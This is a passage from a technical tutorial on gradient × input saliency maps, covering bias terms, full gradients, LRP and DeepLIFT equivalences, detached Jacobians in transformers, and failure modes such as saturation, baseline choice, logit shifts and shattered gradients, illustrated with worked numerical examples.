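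To study all the rows together, they used the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. On ten images, most strengths were close to zero, and the input and output directions of the stronger pairs were nearly the same. The network therefore roughly projects the noisy image onto a small set of patterns and discards the rest. These patterns looked like features of the photograph, and together they could represent almost all of the clean image. The number of patterns, measured by the sum of the squared strengths, fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level.

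*Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) later applied this analysis to a bias-free denoiser whose Jacobian is exactly symmetric by design, so its input and output directions match up to sign. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) describes 2023 work by Kadkhodaie and others that found similar adaptive filters in the denoisers of diffusion models, a type of image generator.

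For these networks, f(x) = J(x)x follows from algebra, but the claims about averages, edges and patterns come from observing trained networks. Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local" because a small change to the image can switch units on or off and so change the filters. Denoising is also unusually easy to interpret this way, because a clean pixel is naturally an average of noisy pixels, whereas a logit for "dog" isn't an average of anything in the photograph.

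### What a bias does to the sum

Suppose we add a bias of −0.5 to the first hidden unit of our network, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5). At (2, 1), h₁ falls from 1 to 0.5. It stays positive, so the Jacobian and the scores don't change, but the logits do.

| | scores | sum of scores | contribution of the bias | logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, −1) | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

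h₁ has a weight of 2 in A and −1 in B, so its bias of −0.5 contributes −1 to A and 0.5 to B. In general, a ReLU network with biases computes f(x) = J(x)x + b(x). The term b(x), which Mohan and colleagues call the net bias, combines the effects of all the biases at the current input.

The other version of completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output and its value at an input of zeros. The scores meet this requirement in a linear model, where the output at zero is the bias. In our network, however, A is 0 at (0, 0), so the difference is 4, but the scores sum to 5. The bias of −0.5 lowers A by 1 at (2, 1) but has no effect at (0, 0), because h₁ is off there.

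The net bias depends on which units are on, so it can carry information about the input. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a model using only the net bias correctly classified more than 30 per cent of test images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with about 1 per cent for random guessing. A heatmap that omits the net bias can therefore miss a substantial part of what determines the classification.

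The gap between J(x)x and the model's output varies. In the ordinary denoisers that Mohan and colleagues tested, the net bias was small for noise levels within the training range, so J(x)x accounted for most of the output. Beyond that range, the net bias grew dramatically and denoising got much worse. You can measure the gap on your own model with one forward-mode pass.

Switching off the bias parameters may not be enough to make the scores add up to the output. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which, after training, subtracts a stored average μ from each channel and divides by a stored spread *s*. This adds a constant of −μ/*s*, even if the layer has no bias parameter. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Mohan and colleagues removed both kinds.

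### Full gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret account for the gap by giving the biases scores of their own. They treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. The extended network has no biases, so the earlier proof applies, and

f(x) = Σ x_i ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j ∂f/∂b_j.

The second sum runs over all the biases in the network. The same backward pass can compute the derivatives with respect to the biases, as it already does in training. In our example, ∂A/∂b is 2 and *b* is −0.5, so their product is the missing −1. The paper calls the combination of input gradients and bias terms the full-gradient representation. For activation functions other than ReLUs, it treats the difference between the function's output and its slope times its input as an additional implicit bias, so the sum is exact by definition.

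Sarpong and Commey point out that these scores sum to the output itself rather than to its difference from a baseline. Read literally, their formula adds all the bias contributions to every feature's score. In our example, this would give 5 and −2 for A, which sum to 3 instead of 4. The original formula counts each bias once and keeps it separate from the features.

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that no map with one score per feature can have two desirable properties at once, even if the bias terms are divided among the features. First, the map should stay the same as the input moves within a region where the network is linear. The raw gradient map does this, but gradient × input doesn't, because its scores change with the input. Second, one should be able to recover the output from the map and the input, a looser form of completeness than requiring the scores to sum to the output. Within one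 region, a network with *d* features has *d* slopes and a constant, and *d* scores can't encode *d* + 1 independent numbers if the map varies continuously with them. Our network shows the problem at (2, 1), where the gradient for A is (3, −1) with or without the bias, but A is 4 with it and 5 without it. In a bias-free ReLU network, the constant is always zero, and the raw gradient map has both properties.

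The bias terms belong to hidden units, so showing them on the input requires further choices. In a convolutional layer, each hidden unit corresponds to a position in the image, so the bias terms form small pictures. Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale each picture to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the input and add them all to the gradient × input map. They call the resulting heatmap FullGrad and stress that it is approximate. Its values no longer sum to the output, and it omits the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. According to the 2024 review, nobody had yet established how to adapt the heatmap to text or tables.

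Taking absolute values helps in some uses and hurts in others. A version that kept the signs was better at choosing which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, but did worse in removal tests on photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise choosing the processing to suit the application.

### When the score equals ε-LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the value of an output and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it in proportion to how much each contributed. One variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number, ε, to the denominators of these proportions to avoid dividing by zero. DeepLIFT also runs the network on a baseline input and passes back the difference between the original output and the baseline output. Its usual version, the Rescale rule, compares how much each nonlinearity's input and output changed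 from the baseline.

Although these procedures look quite different from differentiation, Ancona and colleagues prove that both amount to backpropagation with another factor in place of the slope of a nonlinearity *f* at its input *z*. Bars mark the values at the baseline.

| method | factor at each nonlinearity | final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| gradient × input | f′(z) | x |
| ε-LRP | f(z)/z | x |
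| DeepLIFT | (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) | x − x̄ |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Gradient × input therefore equals ε-LRP if ReLUs are the only nonlinearities and ε is negligible, whether or not the network has biases. Ancona et al. credit this result to Shrikumar et al. (2016) and Kindermans et al. (2016). They also show that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros if the network has no biases and *f*(0) = 0 for every nonlinearity. All three methods therefore agree on a bias-free ReLU network.

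With the bias of −0.5, the scores from gradient × input and ε-LRP no longer add up to A. Both methods give (6, −1), and ε-LRP assigns the remaining −1 to the bias. For DeepLIFT, the input to h₁ rises from −0.5 at the baseline to 0.5, while its output rises from 0 to 0.5, so the factor is 0.5 instead of 1. The scores become (4, 0), which sum to 4, the difference between A and its value at the baseline. But this completeness doesn't make DeepLIFT's scores better estimates of the effect of removing a feature. Setting x₁ to zero lowers A by 3, which is closer to DeepLIFT's 4 than to gradient × input's 6. But setting x₂ to zero raises A by 1, which matches gradient × input's score of −1, while DeepLIFT gives x₂ a score of 0.

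The choice of nonlinearity can matter more than the biases. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. At *z* = 2 it equals 0.96, but its slope is only 0.07, so gradient × input gives a score of 0.14. ε-LRP replaces the slope with the ratio f(z)/z, which here is 0.96/2 = 0.48, and gives a score of 0.96, the full output. Multiplying this ratio by *z* returns f(z) for any function, so the score always equals the nonlinearity's output. In practice, this fails for functions like the sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at zero, because the ratio becomes very large for small inputs. At *z* = 0.01 it is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP produced no meaningful attributions in networks that use such functions.

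Their proofs assume that the network never multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. They found that DeepLIFT loses completeness and gives poor results in recurrent networks whose gates multiply such quantities. Most large language models are transformers, which multiply such quantities throughout.

### Normalisation, gates and attention

A normalisation layer rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. In its simplest form it divides a vector by its length, n(x) = x/|x|, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The Jacobian at this point is:

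| | derivative in x₁ | derivative in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| first output, 0.6 | 0.128 | −0.096 |
| second output, 0.8 | −0.096 | 0.072 |

The scores for the first output are 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 and 4 × −0.096 = −0.384, which sum to zero. The scores for the second output also sum to zero. This follows from Euler's theorem, because making the vector longer doesn't change the output, so the layer has degree 0. Language models divide by the root mean square or the standard deviation instead of the length, but the scores still sum to zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

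Gradient × input can be useless for text if the model normalises each token's embedding before doing anything else with it. Stretching the embedding then has no effect on any output, so the dot product of the embedding with its gradient is zero. Every token therefore scores zero, however much the model depends on it. Many models also pass the embedding around the normalisation through a skip connection. The scores then needn't be zero, but there is no reason for them to sum to the output.

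We can make the scores add up to the output again by treating the denominator as a constant. If we fix it at 5, the layer divides each feature by 5, so its Jacobian has 0.2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The scores are then (0.6, 0) for the first output and (0, 0.8) for the second.

Gated activation functions multiply a number by a gate that depends on the same number. For example, Swish in its basic form computes *z* times the sigmoid of *z*. Golden lists Swish as the activation function of the Qwen 3 language models. Its slope includes a term for how the gate changes with *z*, and the output has no such term. If we hold the gate constant, the slope is the value of the gate.

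| z | Swish(z) | z × ordinary slope | z × gate held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.24 |

At −2 the ordinary score has the wrong sign. The frozen gate equals Swish(z)/z, the factor that ε-LRP would use, so freezing the gate is the same as applying ε-LRP to Swish. GELU, the activation function in Google's Gemma 3 models, also multiplies its input by a gate, so the same approach works for it.

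Attention lets one token collect information from others. The model computes a query for the collecting token, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. It multiplies the query by each key, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values. For example, if the query is 1, the two keys are 1 and −1, and the values are 10 and 0, then the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 8.81. If we treat the keys as fixed, gradient × input gives 8.81 to the first value, 0 to the second and 2.10 to the query, a total of 10.91. The query gets a score because changing it would change the weights. If we hold the weights constant, the query scores zero and the total equals the output, 8.81.

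### The detached Jacobian

Golden applies these changes throughout a language model. The software runs the model as usual, but during the backward pass it treats the normalisation denominators, gates and attention weights as constants. Programmers call this detaching them. It leaves the model's output unchanged and changes only the derivatives. The result is a detached Jacobian, J⁺, with one matrix for each input token, and the output is

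y = Σ_t J⁺_t x_t,

where x_t is the embedding of token *t* and *y* is the model's final hidden state.

The idea combines earlier ones. Golden writes that Mohan and colleagues had already detached the variance in their batch normalisation, and that Elhage and others had frozen the attention weights of small transformers in 2021. Other researchers have tackled the problem with relevance propagation. Ali and others published rules for transformers, called conservative propagation, in 2022, and Achtibat and others published AttnLRP in 2024.

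Golden tested the method on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and shows further examples from Phi 4, OLMo 2, a Mistral model and a distilled DeepSeek model. For prompts such as "The bridge out of Marin is the", the ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the model's output. The detached Jacobian matched the output with a relative error (the length of the difference divided by the length of the output) on the order of 10⁻¹⁴. The calculation used double-precision numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, so rounding would be expected to cause errors of this size. Results in single precision, which carries about seven digits, or half precision, which carries about three, would match less closely.

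The match depends on the model's linear layers having no biases, which Golden says is true of many models with published weights. A bias in the queries or keys would not break the match, though, since it affects only the attention weights, which the method holds constant. A bias in the values would leave a gap like the one in our small network.

Computing the full matrices is slow. For Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, and computing the matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds on a graphics processor. Golden needs the full matrices to find their singular vectors, the input and output directions that Mohan and colleagues also studied. As with the denoisers, a few directions account for most of each matrix. For the bridge prompt, the main input directions were closest to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the main output directions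 were closest to plausible next words, such as "most" and "first". The input and output directions nearly coincide in a denoiser, but they differ here because a language model uses the words it receives to predict a different word.

Scoring the tokens for one logit takes a single backward pass with the same quantities detached, so it needs about as much compute as ordinary gradient × input.

### What freezing costs

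In a bias-free ReLU network, a row of the Jacobian gives the output's response to a small change in the input, and multiplying that row by the input, feature by feature, gives each feature's share of the current output. Treating parts of a transformer as constants when computing the gradient preserves this division, but the gradient then no longer gives the transformer's actual response to a small change.

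In the earlier attention example, the query scored zero, but changing it from 1 to −1 reverses the attention weights and lowers the output from 8.81 to 1.19. The query determined which value the model used, but the frozen scores attribute the output only to the value. In a real model, a single token's embedding supplies its query, key and value, so its score includes its contribution through the value but not its effect on the attention weights.

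The scores also miss effects that pass through the other frozen quantities. At (3, 4), the normalisation layer's second feature scores zero for the first output, but raising this feature from 4 to 6 lowers that output from 0.6 to 0.45 because the vector gets longer. For Swish at *z* = −2, the frozen slope is 0.12 but the true slope is −0.09, so raising *z* a little lowers the output instead of raising it.

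The frozen scores also depend on how we write the computation. Take the product *ab* again, whose output is 100. We can hold *b* constant and give *a* the full 100, hold *a* constant and give it all to *b*, or split the credit equally. All three choices satisfy completeness. The algebra doesn't require us to treat the gate as the constant in Swish, or the weights as the constant in attention, though doing so seems natural because the other factor carries the content.

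Exact reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the scores explain the model. For any function and any nonzero input, multiplying the matrix f(x)xᵀ/|x|² by x reproduces the output exactly. For the normalisation layer at (3, 4), this matrix gives scores of 0.216 and 0.384 for the first output. These sum to 0.6, as do the frozen scores of 0.6 and 0, but the matrix would give the same scores for any function with this output at this input. The argument for the detached Jacobian has to be that it follows the steps of the model's computation, which this matrix ignores.

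The detached Jacobian also reproduces the output only at the input where we computed it. In a bias-free ReLU network, the same Jacobian works for every input that leaves the same units on. But the frozen normalisation layer always divides by 5, so for (6, 8) it returns (1.2, 1.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Golden acknowledges this limit but argues that it matters less for language models, because they only receive the embeddings of actual tokens, not points in between. That is reasonable for small changes to an embedding, but people often want to know what would happen if a word were different. Replacing a word moves the input to another embedding, where the old Jacobian no longer reproduces the output.

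Golden tested whether the matrices capture something meaningful, using the phrase "The Golden Gate", which a model completes with "Bridge". Golden computed a detached Jacobian for this phrase at an intermediate layer, applied it to the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's values. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Without the change, it had described two people beside a building. Golden presents this and similar examples from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B as pilot results. They suggest that the matrix carries the concept of the bridge to new prompts, but they don't test whether removing the token with the highest score would change the answer most.

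## When does the score miss what mattered?

Completeness constrains only the total of the scores. A single feature's score can still be far from the effect of removing that feature, and one input and one ReLU are enough to show it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

### Saturation

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient × input gives x a score of 2 × 0 = 0, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

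This flattening is called saturation, and it can give stronger evidence a lower score. At x = 0.9 the output is 0.9 and so is the score. At x = 1.1 the output is 1 and the score is 0. On a heatmap of a scan, the clearest sign of a disease could therefore be blank, and a doctor might conclude that the model had ignored it. Sundararajan and colleagues propose that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients break this rule, and they say this causes maps to highlight irrelevant parts of a photograph.

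Here the biases account for the output that the score misses. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores sum to the output, so they can't all be zero when the output isn't, but they can still miss a feature that matters. For example, a − ReLU(a − b) computes the smaller of two positive numbers. At a = 1 and b = 3, the output is 1 and b's score is 0, although setting b to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

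Gradient × input can give a feature a score of zero when the output is saturated, and removing features one at a time doesn't always reveal the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). At a = b = 1 both slopes are zero, so both features score zero. The output stays at 1 if we set either feature to 0, and falls only if we set both to 0. Similarly, if either of two spots on a scan is enough for a diagnosis, both spots can score zero, and covering only one leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

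The opposite error occurs just above a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the slope is now 1, so the score is 10.1.

They found the same jump in a trained network. They generated DNA sequences 200 letters long, inserted patterns that two proteins bind to, and trained the network to recognise which patterns were present. Ideally, a stretch of DNA would score higher the more closely it matched a pattern. Instead, gradient × input scores rose suddenly at a certain strength of match and hardly distinguished between matches above it, so some weak chance matches got unduly high scores. They multiplied the gradient by the input's difference from the average letter frequencies, so the jump doesn't come from a poor choice of baseline.

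How often trained networks saturate seems to depend on the task. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, as a black image gradually brightens into a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the finished photograph reveals little about how the output rose. Shrikumar and colleagues tested handwritten digits, using scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. Gradient × input did about as well as integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between a baseline and the input. The researchers infer that saturation and thresholds rarely cause trouble on these digits. One erasing task is only indirect evidence for that, but it suggests that a fault we can construct on paper may not matter much in a given model.

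The best fix for saturation is to measure the total change from the baseline to the input. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises by 1, an average slope of 0.5. DeepLIFT uses this average instead of the local slope, so its score for x is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the threshold example at x = 10.1, its score is 0.1, the same as the output. Averaging the gradients along the path from the baseline to the input gives the same two scores, though *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) treats saturation as a problem for such averages too.

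### Features whose value is zero

A feature with a value of zero always scores zero, however large its derivative. This is harmless if zero means that nothing is there, but it is a serious fault if the zero is itself evidence. For example, the black gap between the two upper strokes of an open-topped handwritten 4 helps distinguish it from a 9. If black is encoded as zero, the gap is blank on the saliency map even if the network relies on it.

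*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal. Gradient × input gives the reading a score of 0, because it multiplies the gradient by the reading. Readings near zero can be even more misleading. Suppose the model's risk score is 10 − 2s, where s is blood sugar in millimoles per litre and a normal reading is about 5. At a reading of 1, the risk score is 8, compared with about 0 at a normal reading. But gradient × input is −2 × 1 = −2, which suggests that the reading lowers the risk.

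| reading | risk score | gradient × input | gradient × (input − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

At a reading of 1 the patient is in danger, but gradient × input gives the reading a score that indicates safety. This is because the method compares the reading with 0, and 1 is safer than 0. A doctor would compare it with a normal reading instead. The last column uses that comparison, and its scores are the ones a doctor would expect.

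Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, report this problem in real recordings. Manometry measures pressure along the gullet during a swallow. In some patients, the wave of muscle contraction that pushes food down is absent, so the pressure is low. With a baseline of zeros, the difference between input and baseline vanishes in the region that shows the disease. Their analysis concerns integrated gradients, but gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the same difference.

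We can give gradient × input any baseline *b* by scoring each feature as (x_i − b_i) · J_ci. Subtracting the average of the training data from every input implicitly makes that average the baseline. But pixels that match the baseline still score zero, whether it is black, the average or any other fixed colour. Ancona and colleagues explain that a baseline has to be a possible input, so we can't distinguish a "missing" feature from one that happens to have the baseline's value. They call zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice.

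Researchers have tried several less uniform baselines for images, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* goes through their drawbacks. A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when we blur them. The most distant possible image avoids zero differences but contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence. Random noise can match the input by chance in some pixels. With integrated gradients, averaging the scores over many noise images reduces this last problem. It doesn't help gradient × input in the same way. The gradient comes from the input alone and is the same for every baseline, so the average of the scores is

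mean of (x_i − b_i) · J_ci = (x_i − mean of b_i) · J_ci.

Averaging the maps from a thousand baselines therefore gives the same map as using the average baseline, and a pixel that matches its value in that average still scores zero.

Geiger and colleagues instead use a generative model to produce a healthy version of the patient's own recording or image, and take that as the baseline. The healthy version should differ from the original only where the disease shows. A zero difference is then useful because it keeps healthy regions blank. They tried two kinds of generative model on three medical datasets, and both gave more accurate attributions than the standard baselines. In a synthetic dataset where they knew the true healthy version, accuracy declined gradually as they moved the baseline from that version towards zeros.

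The worst possible error provably shrinks as the baseline gets closer to the ideal one, but the closer of two baselines isn't guaranteed to give the better map. The map also depends on a second model, the generator. If the generator alters a healthy region by mistake, that region can get a score, and if it leaves a diseased region unchanged, that region stays blank.

In tables, zero may be a code for a category rather than a quantity. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) gives the example of a categorical feature coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3. Category 0 always scores zero, although it is no more "missing" than category 3. A one-hot encoding, with a separate feature for each category, avoids this. In the paper's experiments on tables, the choice of baseline greatly affected the quality of the attributions, and some baselines rarely gave useful ones.

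### Shifted inputs

As the earlier example of temperature in Celsius or kelvin showed, a score depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a model computes 3x. At x = 2, the output and the score are both 6. Now suppose we store the input as x′ = x + 10 and adjust the model's bias to match, so that it computes 3x′ − 30. For the same case, x′ is 12. The output is still 6 and the derivative is still 3, but the score is now 3 × 12 = 36.

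Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested the effect of such shifts on a handwritten-digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and 98.3 per cent test accuracy. They made a second network for images with a constant *m* added to every pixel. Each first-layer neuron applies a ReLU to wᵀx + b, so they cancelled the shift by replacing *b* with b − wᵀm. The two networks therefore have the same weights, and they give the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also give them the same heatmap, which they call input invariance.

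In the first test, the pixels ran from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. In the second encoding, the black background is −1 and the brightest ink is 0, so gradient × input can give the ink a score of zero and the background a nonzero score. Later tests added a fixed picture to every image instead of a single number.

| method | same number added to every pixel | fixed picture added |
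|---|---|---|
| raw gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternNet | same map | same map, by algebra |
| gradient × input | different map | different map |
| layer-wise relevance propagation | different map | different map |
| integrated gradients from zeros | different map | different map |
| integrated gradients from a black image | same map | different map |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

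The three methods in the first row depend on the network's weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. PatternNet and PatternAttribution use statistics of the training data to estimate which variations in the input a neuron responds to, and a shift common to all images doesn't affect these statistics. The "black image" has the dataset's lowest pixel value everywhere, so it shifts with the data when the same constant is added to every pixel, but not when a picture is added.

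Kindermans and colleagues altered the input so that the gradient × input map of a chosen digit would look like a hand-drawn cat. If a pixel has value x and gradient J, and the cat's value there is ŝ, adding ŝ/J − x to the pixel makes its score equal to ŝ. They capped the additions at 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The network classified the digits as before, but the heatmap visibly contained a cat. A person would notice the cat, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that people might not notice a similar distortion in a model of speech or text, where it is hard to judge a map by eye.

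Whether this counts against gradient × input depends on what one expects of it. A contribution is a comparison between the present value and some other value, and comparing with x = 0 is different from comparing with x′ = 0, which corresponds to x = −10. If we state the baseline and convert it along with the data, the scores agree. The baseline x = 0 becomes x′ = 10, and the score is (12 − 10) × 3 = 6. The same fix works for the cat if we also add the cat's picture to the baseline. Integrated gradients from a black image failed that test because the baseline stayed black when the data changed.

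The raw gradient's success is also less impressive because, although a shift in the input doesn't affect it, a change of units does. The reverse is true of gradient × input. The version with a baseline passes both tests if the baseline is converted along with the input. Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalising the data can undo the shifts they tried, but object that this doesn't settle which reference to use in general. They are right, since no formula can determine what counts as absence in a particular application. Sarpong and Commey conclude that attributions are meaningful only relative to such assumptions, and that authors should report those assumptions.

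### Logits with a common term

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount *t* to every logit multiplies every exponential by eᵗ, which cancels when we divide by their sum. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function g(x) of the input. Adding g(x) leaves every probability unchanged for every input, but it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of *g*, which can be anything.

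In our small network without biases, the input (2, 1) gives logits of 5 for A and 2 for B. Adding 10x₂ to both logits raises them to 15 and 12, but the probability of A is still 0.953.

| output | original scores | scores after adding 10x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| logit A | (6, −1) | (6, 9) |
| logit B | (0, 2) | (0, 12) |
| A minus B | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
| log-probability of A | (0.285, −0.142) | (0.285, −0.142) |

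Gradient × input scores x₂ as slight evidence against A in the first network and as the main evidence for A in the second, even though the two networks give the same probabilities on every input. Completeness does not rule this out, because the second network's scores, 6 and 9, add up to its logit of 15.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a standard image classifier. Their *t* was ten times the total activity in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer. They drew the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activity in a late layer rather than the pixels. When they used logits, the altered network's maps highlighted the top left corner whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog. When they used probabilities, the maps didn't change. Lerma and Lucas note that someone could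 upload such a model to a public repository and that users would have trouble noticing, since its predictions are identical. Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because it has no effect on the training loss.

These examples show that a logit's gradient can mislead, not that it usually does. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the maps of ordinary networks look sensible if the training loss allows them to be arbitrary. They suggest that each logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. To test this, they trained versions of a network on small photographs in 100 classes, some with an extra penalty that improved this implicit model and one with a penalty that worsened it. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how accurate the network remained.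 Gradients from the improved versions were better at finding unimportant pixels, even for the ordinary network, where they did better than its own gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation where possible.

A simple remedy is to differentiate a quantity that depends only on the probabilities. The difference between two logits qualifies, because it equals log(P_A/P_B), and any common term cancels. The resulting scores explain the preference for A over B, so we have to choose a rival class B. That is easy for dog against wolf, but harder when many classes are plausible. Subtracting the average over all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, also removes the common term, but in a classifier with 1,000 classes most of that average comes from classes that were never plausible.

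The log-probability avoids this ambiguity by weighting each class by its probability, and a term common to all classes still cancels. Lerma and Lucas recommend the probability, whose map is the same up to scale. But both bring back the first fault in this section, because their scores shrink towards zero as the model grows more confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small irregularities in the network can then dominate the scores.

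We can avoid this by dividing the log-probability's gradient by 1 − P_c. The result is the gradient of the log-odds, log(P_c/(1 − P_c)), and it equals

∇S_c − Σ_{k≠c} [P_k/(1 − P_c)] ∇S_k,

where S_k is the logit of class *k*. This compares the chosen class with the average of its rivals, weighted by their probabilities. The common term still cancels, and the scores no longer fade merely because the model is confident. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference of the logits, so our network gets scores of (6, −3). With more classes, the log-odds are a reasonable choice when no single rival stands out. For a model that one hasn't trained oneself, it is also worth comparing the log-odds map with the logit map, since a large discrepancy shows that the two questions have different answers.

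The gradient isn't fully dependable for any choice of output. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency term, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. Two models can therefore make nearly identical predictions but have very different gradients.

### Slopes and finite changes

People usually read a contribution as an answer to the question of how much the output would change without the feature. For a feature with value x_i and baseline b_i, the exact answer is

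change in output = (x_i − b_i) × average slope between b_i and x_i,

with the other features held fixed. Gradient × input sets the baseline to zero and uses the slope at x_i instead of the average. In the saturation example the average slope is 0.5 and the slope at the input is 0. Just above the threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 and the slope at the input is 1. The zero-valued features and shifted inputs cause trouble through the other factor, because the change starts from a value that nobody would have chosen. Even the exact formula doesn't help with the ambiguity of logits. In the altered network, setting x₂ to 0 really does lower logit A by 9, from 15 to 6. So we have to settle on a meaningful output and a meaningful baseline before asking whether the slope is a good enough approximation.

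The score exactly equals the effect of removing a feature when the output is linear between the baseline and the input. In a ReLU network, with or without biases, this holds if no unit switches on or off along the way. No unit switched when we set x₂ to zero in the small network, so the score of −1 for A was exact. If no unit switches when several features move to their baselines together, their scores add up to the effect of removing them all. For a smooth function, the error is at most half the largest absolute second derivative along the way times the square of the distance. For example, if the second derivative stays between −0.1 and 0.1, a step of 2 gives an error of at most 0.2.

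The approximation is also fine for someone who only wants to know about small changes, such as a drug designer adjusting a molecule slightly. If someone needs only a ranking, the scores can be quite inaccurate as long as their order is right, which may be why gradient × input did well at choosing which parts of digits to erase.

We can check the approximation for a single prediction by setting a feature to its baseline, running the model again and comparing the change in the output with the feature's score. The check should include features that scored near zero, because saturation can give an important feature a score that low. It should also include some groups of features, because when either of two parts of the input is enough to produce the output, removing only one has no effect.

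## Why are the maps noisy and unstable?

A gradient × input map for a photograph of a dog usually looks like speckle, and a pixel with a large positive score may sit next to one with a large negative score. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so most of the speckle must come from the derivatives. The map can also change considerably when the image changes too little to affect the label.

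### Derivatives that jump

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps when the input crosses into a region where different units are on, and deep networks can have very many regions. For example, a layer can compute t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. If we stack five of these layers, the output zigzags between 0 and 1, turning every 1/32, and its slope is either 32 or −32.

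| x | output | derivative | gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.32 | 32 | 16.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | −32 | −17.6 |

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) looked for the same behaviour in networks with random weights. Their simplest networks map one number to another and have 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifts like a random walk, so nearby inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looks like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

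In a deep ReLU network with random, independent weights, the gradients for two inputs can be almost uncorrelated because the inputs share few active paths. A path passes a derivative back only if every ReLU on it is on. Suppose each input switches on half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both inputs. Then half of the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second, so over *L* layers only 1 in 2ᴸ of the first input's active paths is also active for the second. Only these shared paths make the two gradients alike, so their correlation is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 after ten layers.

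Skip connections slow this decay because they give the derivative a route around each layer. With batch normalisation and a factor β that scales what each layer adds, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L). For a 100-layer network, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.7 with β = 0.1 and about 0.1 with β = 1.

These results apply to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The results also come from comparing gradients at different inputs, so they are more directly relevant to instability than to the speckle within a single map.

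### Max pooling and striding

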